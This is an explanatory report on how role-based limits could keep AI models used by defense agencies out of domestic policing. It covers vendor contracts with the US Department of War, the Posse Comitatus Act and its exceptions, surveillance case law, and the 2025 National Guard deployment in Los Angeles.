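# Separating military and police uses of AI: legal precedents, company policies, licenses and technical controls

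## What does it mean to restrict an AI model by role?

A role restriction on an AI model permits a capability for one public function, such as defense, and forbids it for another, such as policing. The idea is much older than AI. Many states keep their soldiers out of ordinary police work, and some also limit what their intelligence services may pass to the police. Those rules developed around organizations with their own staff, weapons and files.

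A general-purpose AI model can serve all of these organizations at once. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, the main model of the American company Anthropic, in November 2024. In August 2025 the company agreed to offer the government version of Claude to all three branches of the federal government, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Companies and legislatures now have to work out whether the old divisions can be maintained when soldiers, analysts and detectives use the same model.

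### Soldiers, police and intelligence services

Armed forces exist mainly to defend the state. DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises governments on controlling their security forces, says in its guide *The Armed Forces* (2022) that armed forces are unlike any other state organization because they may use lethal force offensively and their members may have to give up their lives on duty. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains that in an armed conflict, soldiers may target enemy fighters simply because they are fighters.

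Police have a different job, which ICRC's *Law enforcement* describes as keeping public order, preventing and detecting crime, and helping in emergencies. They also face stricter rules on force, which ICRC lawyers trace to a principle of last resort. Officers therefore need equipment that lets them use different levels of force, and the ICRC considers some military weapons unsuitable for police work.

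Intelligence services differ from the police and the military mostly in their secrecy. They collect information early, often before anyone has committed a crime, and report it to the government. German law distinguishes them sharply from the police, who normally work in the open under detailed rules. The intelligence services work in secret under looser rules and have no police powers. The three are also held accountable in different ways. A police investigation may lead to a trial, where the defendant can challenge the evidence, while an intelligence report usually goes no further than a minister. Soldiers answer to a chain of command with elected civilians at the top.

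States keep these functions apart for several reasons. In *Zambrano Vélez et al. v. Ecuador*, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights wanted a "clear demarcation between military and police duties" because soldiers are trained to fight enemies, while protecting civilians is a job for the police. DCAF adds that armies have often used internal security missions as a pretext for interfering in politics, including through coups. *German secret service law does not have to go into the shredder* (2022), a news report on a later ruling, traces Germany's separation of police and intelligence to the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police. An agency that can secretly watch people on slight grounds and also arrest them is very hard to keep in check. Letting two separate agencies exchange files freely would bring back much of the same problem.

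However, soldiers sometimes do police work. DCAF lists border control, crime investigation and public order among the secondary missions of armed forces. The ICRC finds that armies in current conflicts increasingly have to enforce the law as well as fight, and that it is sometimes hard to tell which set of rules applies. So a unit's function can change while its people and equipment stay the same.

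### How role differs from user, task, data and capability

One contract includes most of these types of restriction. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work to the US Department of War, the executive branch's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025. OpenAI published the main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

The role restriction is a clause that forbids domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, the 1878 statute against using the armed forces to enforce the law, and other law permit it. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. That restriction is by user, so it applies even if an NSA analyst only wants help with a spreadsheet. The ban on independently directing autonomous weapons, where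 law or policy requires human control, restricts a task. Language that OpenAI added on March 2 also covers a kind of data, because it prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal information that the government has bought commercially.

A restriction by capability would go further and remove an ability from the model for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), points out that allied defenders need some of the abilities governments want to restrict, such as finding software vulnerabilities without human help. A role restriction leaves such abilities in the model and limits what they may be used for, to try to avoid depriving defenders of them.

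The drawback of restricting a model by role is that somebody has to know the purpose of each use. A login can establish that the user is a soldier, but not whether the soldier is defending a border or helping to investigate a burglary.

Restricting use by role is harder with general-purpose models than with most older technology. A battle tank's function is obvious, but the purpose of a request to a language model may not be. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) assembled 110 surveillance requests, and some of them, such as one for a facial recognition system with several cameras, could pass for ordinary technical tasks. Text classification, social network analysis and code generation are components of state surveillance systems, but they also have many innocent uses.

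Restricting a model by role is harder when its developer doesn't sell directly to the user. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that some of Anthropic's clients build Claude into their own products and then sell those to the government. Anthropic may then have little idea who is using Claude.

Four kinds of instrument could carry a role restriction:

- A usage policy is a developer's contractual rules on what customers may do with its model. Anthropic's has a government addendum that drops some of the civilian limits. The opposite arrangement is an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the government do anything the law permits, with no further limits from the vendor.
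- A law binds the agency itself, whichever model it buys. *Sovereign by necessity?* urges states that produce frontier AI to legislate for the uses that need state control, and cites the EU's AI Act as an early example.
- An end-use license gives permission to receive a technology on condition that it serves only stated purposes or users. Governments already use such conditions in export control.
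- Technical controls work while the model runs. OpenAI keeps its military deployment in the cloud, where it can run classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses.

### One request, five users

Suppose someone gives a model three files and asks it to identify the people in them. The first holds phone records showing which numbers called each other and which cell towers carried the calls. The second lists camera sightings of faces and license plates, each with a time and place. The third, from a commercial data broker, lists phones by advertising ID, with each phone's coordinates over time but no name.

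The method is ordinary, and its steps are the same no matter who asks. The model, or code that it writes, finds where each phone is at night, matches that location to an address and looks up who lives there. It checks which phones were near a camera at the time of a sighting and discards those that were elsewhere at the next one. It then uses call records to connect the people who remain.

For a soldier abroad in an armed conflict, the main legal question is whether a named person is a fighter. If so, the law of armed conflict may permit an attack. When the people involved are foreigners, a judge ordinarily has no role before the search. But operations against insurgents may take place far from any battlefield, and the ICRC observes that the rules of law enforcement may fit better there. Under those rules, force is a last resort, and soldiers should try to arrest the named person.

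The Posse Comitatus Act restricts how a soldier may use an AI model inside the United States. Finding suspects for local police to arrest may count as executing the laws, which requires authorization from the Constitution or Congress. Defending a base against a foreign attacker probably does not count. If the model is OpenAI's, the company's contract with the Pentagon also applies. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the contract does not permit analysis of bulk data on Americans from data brokers, including location data. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* expresses doubt, because the government has stretched "technically legal" over the past decades to cover sweeping surveillance programs.

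A foreign-intelligence analyst first considers each person's nationality and location. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies require US providers to hand over the communications of non-Americans the agencies believe are abroad. A special court approves the scope of collection once a year. The section covers only communications, so the analyst would need other authority for the camera and broker files. If one of the names turns out to be an American's, the analyst may want to search the collected material for that person's communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that Congress is divided over whether to require a warrant for such searches. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, and Congress had not restored it by early December. NPR's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* explains that collection continues because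 the law allows it until the court's yearly authorization expires.

The Posse Comitatus Act does not restrict immigration officers, because they are civilians. The lack of a warrant has not so far stopped immigration agencies from buying data from brokers either. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and US Customs and Border Protection have both bought phone-location data from commercial suppliers. No court appears to have directly decided whether the government needs a warrant to buy data that it would need a warrant to demand.

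The law is most developed for the city detective, and it protects some of the files more than others. Under a 1979 precedent, the numbers that a suspect dials have no constitutional protection once the phone company holds them. Location data has more protection. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police looking for the robber of a Virginia credit union had obtained a warrant for Google's location data on phones within 150 meters of it. Google first supplied the data without names, then gave the police three names after two rounds of narrowing. The Court held that this was a search, even though it covered only a couple of hours, so police generally need a warrant for it. The Court left open whether this warrant was valid. Google has since moved such data onto users' own devices, but NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026)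 points out that many other apps still collect it. If the detective buys the data instead, the unanswered question about purchases applies again.

In *Chatrie*, the police had to get the names from Google, which they did with a magistrate's warrant. A model that can infer names from other files could let police identify people without asking anyone else.

The law can also forbid the linking itself. Germany's shared counter-terrorism database combines police and intelligence records. Officials may search it for individuals but may not run bulk searches or look for general links between people. The Federal Constitutional Court (2013) counted that limit in the statute's favor but struck down other parts of the statute. Such a limit doesn't require guessing the user's role, but it also blocks searches that a role restriction would have allowed.

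### The five tests

Two restrictions with nearly identical wording can differ greatly in how much they restrain anyone. The five tests for comparing them are how clearly each restriction defines what it prohibits, who can lift it, who can see a breach, who can challenge a breach, and what consequences a breach has.

A restriction first needs to be clear, because a vague one leaves the decision to whoever is using the model. OpenAI's contract excludes "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that clear rules also guide the security authorities and ease their burden in doubtful cases. It rejected a provision on suspects' "contact persons" partly because nobody could predict from the text whom the database would include.

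It matters who can lift a restriction, because the restriction lasts only as long as that party wants it to. The government has a serious argument for holding this power itself, which the Department of War also made in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic. Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that a supplier with no command authority can still narrow a commander's choices by changing its policies, updating the model or withdrawing the service. Because the state remains legally accountable for what its forces do, they think it should also control the limits. But an agency that can rewrite its own limits is barely bound by them. OpenAI tried to address this by tying its contract to the surveillance and weapons rules in force at signing, so that a later change in the law would not loosen the terms.

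A breach can go on indefinitely if nobody notices it, and people whose data is searched see no sign of the search. Outsiders also have difficulty detecting breaches. US agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but auditors have found these incomplete or inaccurate, and reading usage logs often requires insider access, according to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026). Governments also object to vendors controlling the records, because a military operator may then be unable to reconstruct why the model refused a request or altered an answer. Wei and Shu call this problem "audit asymmetry."

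Knowing about a breach is also of little use to someone who cannot contest it. Okello Chatrie could contest one because prosecutors charged him and he could ask a court to exclude the location data. Resch stresses that people in a broker's file get no notice and no such opportunity, and the Federal Constitutional Court found that people in the German database generally had no access to judicial review. A vendor's contract offers the person under surveillance even less recourse, because normally only the parties can enforce it and that person is not one of them.

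Whether a violation has consequences needs a separate test, because a court can find a violation and still leave the outcome unchanged. The trial judge in *Chatrie* concluded that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. NC Criminal Law expects the same outcome after the Supreme Court's ruling. OpenAI names termination as the remedy under its contract with the military and says it does not expect to need it. Termination is an unlikely response to a small breach, or even a series of them, because the company would lose a customer and the military would lose a tool it may have come to depend on.

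## How does American law keep soldiers out of policing?

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon relies on the Posse Comitatus Act to limit domestic law enforcement, so any gap in the Act is likely to be a gap in the contract too.

*Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force*, the current one-sentence version of the Posse Comitatus Act in the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to "willfully" use any part of those services "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws." The penalty is a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. The ban does not apply where the Constitution or an act of Congress "expressly" authorizes the use.

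A posse comitatus is the group of people whom a sheriff or marshal can summon to help enforce the law. In 1854 Attorney General Caleb Cushing declared that it included soldiers, even when they served in units under their own officers. Federal marshals were then enforcing the Fugitive Slave Act, which required them to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Under Cushing's doctrine, the marshals could call on troops without going through the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (updated 2018).

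Federal troops stayed in the South after the Civil War. In the 1876 presidential election, some of them stood near polling places in Florida, South Carolina and Louisiana so that newly enfranchised Black men could vote. The Republican Rutherford Hayes won narrowly after disputed victories in those three states, and Southern Democrats wanted the troops gone. The Democratic majority in the House attached the Posse Comitatus Act to an Army funding bill, which became law on June 18, 1878. The Act's sponsor, William Kimmel, warned that a president could use the Army to "substitute his will for law." In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025), a ruling on that year's troop deployment in Los Angeles, Judge Charles Breyer doubted that this concern was the main motive. He called the Act in many ways a referendum on whether Black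 Americans could vote in Southern states.

The Posse Comitatus Act originally had a fairly narrow target. When President Chester Arthur asked Congress to loosen it in the 1880s, the Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the Act was meant to stop local marshals from borrowing troops. The committee believed the president could still use the Army under military command.

### The services and acts it covers

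The 1878 Act covered only the Army. Congress later added the Air Force and, in December 2021, the Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force. The Navy and Marines were already following much the same rule under military regulations.

A companion statute, 10 U.S.C. 275, requires the secretary of defense to issue regulations that keep service members from taking a direct part in searches, seizures, arrests and similar activities, unless another law authorizes it. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3025.21* (2013) contains those regulations. With some exceptions, its list of forbidden acts includes:

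- stopping vehicles, searching people or property, and making arrests
- questioning witnesses or suspects
- using or threatening force, except in defense of oneself or certain others
- collecting evidence, controlling crowds or traffic, and running checkpoints
- watching or pursuing people, vehicles, transactions or places, and working undercover
- forensic testing for a civilian investigation

Much of this list concerns soldiers on the street, but the bans on surveillance and evidence collection also apply to desk work. They would probably bar an Army analyst from using a model to identify a burglar from phone records.

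The companion statute may be narrower than the Defense Department's instruction. In 1991 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, approved the use of military personnel to scan private property from the air with infrared sensors. It reasoned that "search" in the statute means, at most, a search involving physical contact with civilians or their property. If so, going through a database is not a search, and only the instruction's wording on surveillance restricts it.

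The rules also differ on whom they cover. The instruction applies to the department's civilian employees and to contractors who support it. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, considers civilian employees to be outside the "armed forces" under the Act. An AI company's engineers who ran a model for the Army would come under the instruction, but perhaps not under the criminal statute.

### The tests from Wounded Knee

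Courts had little reason to define "execute the laws" until 1973, when some 200 members of the American Indian Movement occupied the village of Wounded Knee in South Dakota. About 350 federal officers surrounded them. The Army sent observers and kept 1,000 soldiers ready but never deployed them. National Guard units supplied surveillance aircraft and other equipment.

Prosecutors later charged several people with obstructing officers who were "lawfully engaged" in their duties. The defendants replied that the officers were not acting lawfully if the military help was illegal. The judges had to decide how much help was too much, and they came up with three tests. Military help violates the Act if it meets any one of them:

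- **Direct active use.** Civilian officers use military investigators to do police work, such as gathering evidence against a suspect.
- **Pervasive involvement.** The military's part in an operation is so extensive that it pervades what the civilian officers do.
- **Military power over civilians.** Troops regulate, forbid or compel what civilians do, for instance by blocking a road.

Breyer thinks all three tests distinguish between troops who enforced the law or actively helped enforce it and troops whose involvement was too indirect to matter. The cases give a better idea of where courts draw that line.

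| Case | What the military did | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| *Hartley* (1986) | The Air Force told civilian authorities about an unidentified aircraft | No |
| *Bacon* (1988) | One Army investigator worked with a sheriff's office on a drug case | No |
| *Yunis* (1991) | The Navy housed and transported a prisoner in FBI custody | No |
| *Kahn* (1994) | The Navy provided ships and backup for the search of a drug-smuggling vessel | No |
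| *Walden* (1974) | Three Marines worked undercover for the Treasury Department in a firearms investigation | Yes, of Navy regulations |
| *Dreyer* (2015) | A Navy investigator looked for child pornography on computers across Washington State | Yes |

Most defendants who argue that the military was unlawfully involved in policing lose. Courts usually allow passive or isolated military help to police, but are more likely to object when the help is systematic.

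*Dreyer* is the closest of these cases to a dispute over AI. The Navy monitored every computer in the state that it could reach, whether or not the owner had any link to the military. The government argued this was allowed because some owners might be service members. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said such a rule would make the Act's restrictions "entirely meaningless." The full court agreed that the investigation broke the rules. The military can therefore break these rules using only software, which is hard to reconcile with the Office of Legal Counsel's emphasis on physical contact.

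### The ways around the ban

The Insurrection Act is the broadest exception. It is a group of statutes, with origins in the 1790s, that let the president use troops to enforce the law in three situations:

- A state's legislature asks for help against an insurrection, or its governor does if the legislature cannot meet (section 251).
- Obstruction or rebellion makes it "impracticable" to enforce federal law through the ordinary courts (section 252).
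- Violence or conspiracy deprives people of constitutional rights that the state cannot or will not protect, or obstructs federal law (section 253).

The president must also issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. Only section 251 requires a request from the state. In 1957 President Eisenhower used the other two to send the 101st Airborne Division to Little Rock, where Arkansas's governor was resisting a court order to desegregate a school. The original 1792 law let the president act against obstruction of federal law only after a judge had confirmed that the courts and marshals could not cope, but Congress dropped that condition when it renewed the law, so the president now makes the finding alone. The Office of Legal Counsel advised in 2008 that there must still be an actual obstruction of federal law or a breakdown in the state's ability to protect federal rights.

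The Act does not apply to National Guard troops while their governor commands them, either on state active duty or under Title 32, where the federal government pays them but the governor keeps control. It applies once the president takes command. A Guard soldier who could lawfully run a checkpoint under the governor could therefore break the law by continuing to run it under the president.

Even the people involved can misunderstand when soldiers may enforce the law. During the 1992 Los Angeles riots, the president took command of the California National Guard under the Insurrection Act, so its troops could legally have continued enforcing the law. The Congressional Research Service reports that their work may have been hampered by a mistaken belief that the Posse Comitatus Act now prohibited this.

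The Coast Guard is an armed service that Congress has expressly told to enforce the law, so it can board a smuggler's boat and arrest the crew. It normally belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, but it would keep its police powers if the president moved it to the Navy.

Congress has also authorized the military to support the police without taking part in policing. Courts in the Wounded Knee cases had disagreed about which kinds of help were lawful, and in 1981 Congress passed statutes that allow the military to share information, lend equipment and train officers. A 2016 addition, which matters more for AI, lets the military provide intelligence analysis to police agencies that request help against drug trafficking or transnational organized crime. An Army analyst who used a model to map a drug trafficking network for a police department might be acting lawfully, but the same work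 on a string of burglaries would look like forbidden surveillance.

Presidents have claimed another exception that no statute mentions, an inherent power to use troops to protect federal property, personnel and functions. They derive it from the president's constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Supreme Court suggested that a president could send soldiers to guard the mail, and in *In re Debs* (1895), after a national railway strike, it wrote that the Army could clear obstructions to the mail and to commerce. The Senate's negotiator in 1878 also said that the word "expressly" would leave the president's constitutional powers intact. Defense Department regulations still list the protection of federal property as an exception.

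Breyer rejected the claim. He reasoned that an implied power cannot satisfy a statute that demands express authorization. *Neagle* was about whether California could prosecute a US marshal, and *Debs* was about the powers of the federal government as a whole. He relied instead on *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills based on the same constitutional duty. He also worried that the power would have no clear limit, since tax agents and workplace inspectors face some danger too and troops could accompany all of them. But he accepted that soldiers who guard a federal building are usually not enforcing the law.

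His reading fits the text better, but it is the view of one trial judge. Just Security, a legal journal, notes that the Supreme Court has not expressly ruled out a deployment based on inherent authority.

Under the military-purpose doctrine, the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to work that the armed forces do mainly for military reasons, even if it also helps the police. For example, military police can arrest a drunk driver on a base and hand the driver over to local police, trace stolen Army rifles, or investigate a soldier's crimes in town. Courts are much less consistent in cases about civilians off base. Some accept any logical connection to the military, while others require a clear and specific one.

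How strict the doctrine is depends on how "military purpose" is defined. Shortly after September 11, 2001, the Office of Legal Counsel advised that domestic operations against foreign terrorists were military, even if they involved arrests, wiretaps, roadblocks and searches for suspects. In 2008 the office warned against relying on that opinion, though it still thought that force used under Congress's 2001 authorization could count as military action.

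### Taking command of the National Guard

A separate statute, 10 U.S.C. 12406, lets the president take control of Guard troops from a governor in three cases: when there is an invasion or the danger of one, when there is a rebellion or the danger of one, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws."

Section 12406 determines who commands the troops, while the Posse Comitatus Act limits what they may do afterward. A president could break section 12406 in taking over a Guard unit even if the unit never leaves its barracks, or could take over a unit lawfully and then break the Posse Comitatus Act by having it make arrests.

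The government has argued that the third condition is itself an exception to the Act. The argument has some merit because it seems odd to let a president call up troops when the laws cannot be executed and then forbid those troops to execute them. Breyer answered that such an exception would leave almost nothing of the Act. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit had held that courts should check only whether the president had a plausible, good-faith basis for using section 12406. Under that test, a president could point to widespread tax avoidance, declare the tax laws unenforceable and send in the Guard to enforce them.

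The Supreme Court linked the two statutes differently in *Trump v. Illinois*, a preliminary ruling of December 23, 2025. The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military rather than civilian officers. On that reading, a president who relies on the third condition must be unable to execute the laws even with the military. The majority inferred that the condition probably applies only where the military could legally execute the laws, which the Posse Comitatus Act rarely allows.

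The government had also argued that protecting federal agents is not executing the laws, so the Act did not forbid it. According to Reason's *Executive Power* (2025), the majority replied that if so, it was hard to see how the same work could count as executing the laws under section 12406. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the outcome but would have ruled only on the narrower ground that the president had never determined that the regular military was unable to do the job.

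If the ruling stands, the third condition is of little use to a president who lacks some other authority to use troops as police. The Insurrection Act would provide that authority, but it also lets the president call up the Guard, so section 12406 would add little.

Courts have also become less deferential to the president about the facts. *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (Somin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the court gave the president only limited deference and read "rebellion" narrowly.

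### Prosecutions, evidence and lawsuits

Prosecutors appear to have used the Act only twice, both times shortly after it passed. They would have to show that the violation was willful, which probably means that the accused deliberately disregarded the law. They also work for the executive branch, which would usually have given the orders. Breyer found it implausible that Congress had left enforcement entirely to the branch it was trying to restrain.

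Criminal defendants raise the Act more often, usually to keep evidence out of court, and they seldom succeed. In *Walden* the judges found that using the Marines had broken the rules, but they admitted the evidence because the violation seemed unintentional and unlikely to recur. They warned that "widespread or repeated violations" might lead them to exclude evidence in future cases. The panel in *Dreyer* thought violations had reached that level and excluded the evidence. The full Ninth Circuit reversed the exclusion because the government was already correcting the problem. Courts in three states have been stricter and have excluded evidence from undercover soldiers who had targeted civilian drug dealers with no connection to the military.

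People who want compensation have an even harder time, because the Posse Comitatus Act gives them no right to sue for damages. In *Bissonette v. Haig* (1985), which also arose from Wounded Knee, a federal appeals court held that a violation of the Act might be an unreasonable search or seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which could support a claim against the officials responsible. The government itself is liable only for what its employees do within the scope of their authority, so it can defend against a suit by arguing that its own soldiers broke the Act.

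A state may have a better chance of being allowed to sue. Breyer let California sue because the Constitution leaves policing to the states and federal troops had intruded on that power. He rejected the state's claims about economic losses and its residents' fear because they lacked proof. He then ordered the defense secretary and the department to stop using troops in California for arrests, searches, crowd control and other police work, but did not require them to withdraw any troops. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit (Shumate, McArthur and colleagues, 2025, *Brief for Appellants*).

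### The Act under the five tests

The Posse Comitatus Act is clear enough about a soldier who arrests a shoplifter, but much less clear about a military analyst who finds the shoplifter in a database. The analyst's case may depend on how many other people's records were searched, who asked for the search and whether it had a military purpose. The list in the Defense Department's instruction is more precise than the statute, but the department wrote it and can revise it.

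Congress can create exceptions to the ban on using soldiers as police, and it has made many. The larger weakness is that the president can lift the ban through the Insurrection Act without asking Congress, a court or the state concerned. The Act sets conditions, and courts may be increasingly willing to check whether they are met, but normally only after the troops have arrived. *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (McCord, 2026) calls the present authorities outdated and open to abuse, and proposes a single statute with enforceable limits and judicial review.

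The Posse Comitatus Act gets much of its force from the fact that people can see when it is broken, as when soldiers block a street. It would lose that force if the military's contribution were a list of names produced by an AI model, which the public would not see. Courts reviewed the searches in *Dreyer* and *Chatrie* because they led to prosecutions.

States and criminal defendants can, within limits, challenge a breach of the rules that keep soldiers out of policing. Someone the military has only watched would struggle to bring a case, even after finding out about the surveillance.

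Violating the Posse Comitatus Act is punishable by prison, but in practice a violation is more likely to lead to an injunction or to no penalty at all. The Congressional Research Service concludes that compliance ordinarily comes from the military's own restraint, and officers have long avoided police work that they believe the Act forbids. But this restraint depends on officers recognizing police work when they are asked to do it, which is harder when the work is done on a computer than when it involves staffing a roadblock.

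## Has the American rule held when tested?

According to the government's lawyers, no court had let anyone enforce the Posse Comitatus Act against the government in a civil suit until 2025. The Act's record before then consists mostly of deployments that presidents authorized under an exception, plus a few that went wrong.

### Four earlier deployments

In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school. President Eisenhower took command of the same Guard under the Insurrection Act, an exception to the rule against military policing. Little Rock is still the best argument for that exception, because the state's own forces were helping to defy a federal court.

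A decade later, after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., President Johnson ordered troops to help local authorities with domestic surveillance, again under the Insurrection Act. A group of citizens sued, arguing that the surveillance discouraged them from speaking freely. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court held that they could not sue because they had not shown a real injury. It added that federal courts could hear claims from people whom a military intrusion had actually harmed. This leaves little recourse for people who only know, or suspect, that the Army has a file on them.

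The 1992 Los Angeles riots illustrated a practical reason for keeping soldiers out of policing. In Compton, police officers at a domestic dispute asked the Marines with them for cover. Police use the word to mean aiming at a building and being ready to fire, but Marines use it to mean shooting, and they fired some 200 rounds into the house without hitting anyone. The troops had full legal authority to be there, but that did not make them better at police work.

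In May 1997 four Marines were hiding near Redford, Texas, to watch for drug smugglers on behalf of the Border Patrol. One of them shot and killed Esequiel Hernandez, an 18-year-old American who was herding goats and carrying a rifle. The Marines said he had fired toward them. The law permitted their mission, surveillance in support of civilian officers, and grand juries declined to indict the Marine who shot him. Political pressure over the death nevertheless led the Pentagon to suspend armed ground missions of this kind on the border.

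### What the troops in Los Angeles were allowed to do

On June 6, 2025, immigration officers arrested 44 people in Los Angeles, and protests followed. The next day President Trump put 2,000 members of the California National Guard under federal command. Two days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added another 2,000 and sent about 700 Marines. Democracy Docket's *Appeals Court Upholds Trump's Control of California National Guard* notes that no president since 1965 had activated a state's Guard without a request from its governor. Trump relied on section 12406, the statute for taking command of the Guard, rather than the Insurrection Act.

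The government and Judge Charles Breyer disagreed about how serious the unrest was. The government's appeal brief, by Shumate and colleagues, describes protesters throwing concrete and using dumpsters as a battering ram against the garage gate of a federal building. City police took almost an hour and a half to arrive, and their chief later said they had been "overwhelmed." Breyer found that local police had stayed in control. The record of the first two days showed one injured federal officer and minor damage to two federal buildings.

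Army planners initially interpreted the law strictly. At a June 7 briefing, an Army official who used to teach a course on the subject said Guard troops would lose the power to enforce the law once the president took command, and everyone present agreed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the training slides listed twelve forbidden functions, including arrests, searches and interrogation.

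The slides showed four of the twelve in red: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. Instructors told the troops that a "constitutional exception" allowed these four when they were protecting federal property, personnel or functions. A witness testified that this instruction came "all the way from the top" of the Defense Department. The instruction was only oral until June 23, when Hegseth put it in writing and added temporary detention and brief searches for weapons.

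The exception made the word "protection" very important. On June 10 an Army representative emailed federal agencies that their requests for troops should say "protection" instead of "security," and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance." The Army would have to refuse any request that could not be reworded this way. The representative treated the rule as a real limit but also explained how to get past it. Any restriction that depends on the requester's description of a task has this weakness, including one on an AI model.

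### What they did

The task force answered 64 requests for help. Through mid-July, its troops went along on about three quarters of immigration officers' enforcement operations in the Los Angeles area. The Marines only guarded federal buildings. The trial covered five operations in detail:

| Operation | Troops | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Long Beach, June 13 | Not stated | Blocked a main road while agents looked for someone who had thrown rocks at a protest |
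| Mecca, June 18 | Over 300 | Formed a perimeter with riot shields and vehicles during a drug raid by about 200 agents |
| MacArthur Park, July 7 | About 80 | Blocked traffic beside the park while federal officers marched through it |
| Carpinteria, July 10 | 100 to 120 | Helped block a road near a cannabis farm and turned back a woman with a megaphone |
| Camarillo, July 10 | About 80 | Formed a perimeter after crowds threw rocks and damaged federal vehicles |

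Camarillo is the government's best case. The agency in charge had canceled its request for troops and asked again only when its officers were in trouble. At Mecca and Carpinteria, by contrast, planners had identified no specific threat. The agency at Carpinteria wanted soldiers for the roadblocks because using its own officers would have slowed the raid.

The MacArthur Park operation was meant as a "show of presence." The first plan would have put military vehicles on the road through the middle of the park on Father's Day. Major General Scott Sherman, the task force commander, objected because the park would be crowded. Gregory Bovino, a senior homeland security official, responded by questioning Sherman's loyalty to the country. Hegseth eventually approved a version that kept the troops on the edge of the park on an ordinary Monday. Nobody resisted, so the soldiers never had to protect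 anyone. Sherman's objection changed the operation, though he was worried about crowds at least as much as about the law.

### Breyer's ruling and the government's answer

In June, California asked Breyer to apply the Posse Comitatus Act, but he found too little evidence at that point that troops were breaking it or about to. He ruled for the state on September 2, after a three-day trial in August. By then he had photographs, internal emails and sworn testimony, with some of the evidence coming from Carpinteria's vice mayor, who had filmed the roadblock.

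Breyer concluded that the roadblocks, perimeters and shows of force gave the military power over civilians, and that soldiers who matched or outnumbered the agents pervaded the agents' work. He thought the scale of the deployment distinguished it from the isolated help that earlier courts tolerated. A Marine had also handcuffed a veteran outside a federal building for 25 minutes and then handed him over to federal officers. That looks more like an arrest than anything in the table, but Breyer excused it because it happened only once.

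Breyer also found that the violations were willful. Officials had contradicted their own training slides, coached agencies on wording and barely coordinated with local police, who were to get two hours' notice of the MacArthur Park operation. He thought any inherent power the president might have to protect federal staff could not cover troops whose job was to be seen or to save agents time.

The government's reply is partly persuasive. It points out that the Guard did not investigate crimes, execute warrants or make arrests, and Breyer did not find that it had. The government sees the perimeters as the same kind of help the Navy gave when federal appeals judges allowed it to provide backup while civilian officers searched ships. But the perimeters controlled where the public could drive, which a ship standing by at sea does not do. The Defense Department's own instruction lists crowd and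 traffic control among the things soldiers may not do for the police.

On willfulness, Breyer cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Bryan v. United States* (1998) for the principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse, while the government cites the same decision for the requirement that offenders know their conduct is unlawful. The government probably has the better argument about ordinary soldiers, because their superiors had told them the missions were legal. Its argument is less convincing for the officials who devised the exception.

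The government's strongest argument may be about who can sue. The Act is a criminal statute that gives states no right to sue, so California had to show that officials had plainly exceeded their powers. The government says this requires a blatant violation, and Breyer himself had written that earlier cases did not "provide clear answers." A higher court could agree with him about what the troops did and still throw out the case.

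No higher court appears to have decided the matter. The Ninth Circuit put Breyer's order on hold soon after he issued it, and it was still on hold in mid-December 2025. In early 2026 the government tried to drop two other appeals in the California litigation. *Defendants-Appellants' Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (Shumate, McArthur and colleagues, 2026) lists only those two, so the request did not cover the Posse Comitatus appeal.

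### How the deployment ended

The deployment shrank long before a court stopped it. The Marines had left by August 8, about 300 Guard members remained in mid-August, and OPB's *Judge orders Trump to end California National Guard troop deployment* (2025) reports that around 100 were in the Los Angeles area by December. After a judge blocked the administration from taking over Oregon's Guard, it sent some of the California Guard members there, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization*.

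On December 10, Breyer ruled that the president no longer had grounds under section 12406 to keep command of the Guard, because Los Angeles had been calm for months. That order finally ended the deployment, but it did not concern police work. The Ninth Circuit (2025) paused the part that returned the troops to the governor's command but not the part that blocked the deployment, and the California Attorney General's Office says the soldiers left the streets that month.

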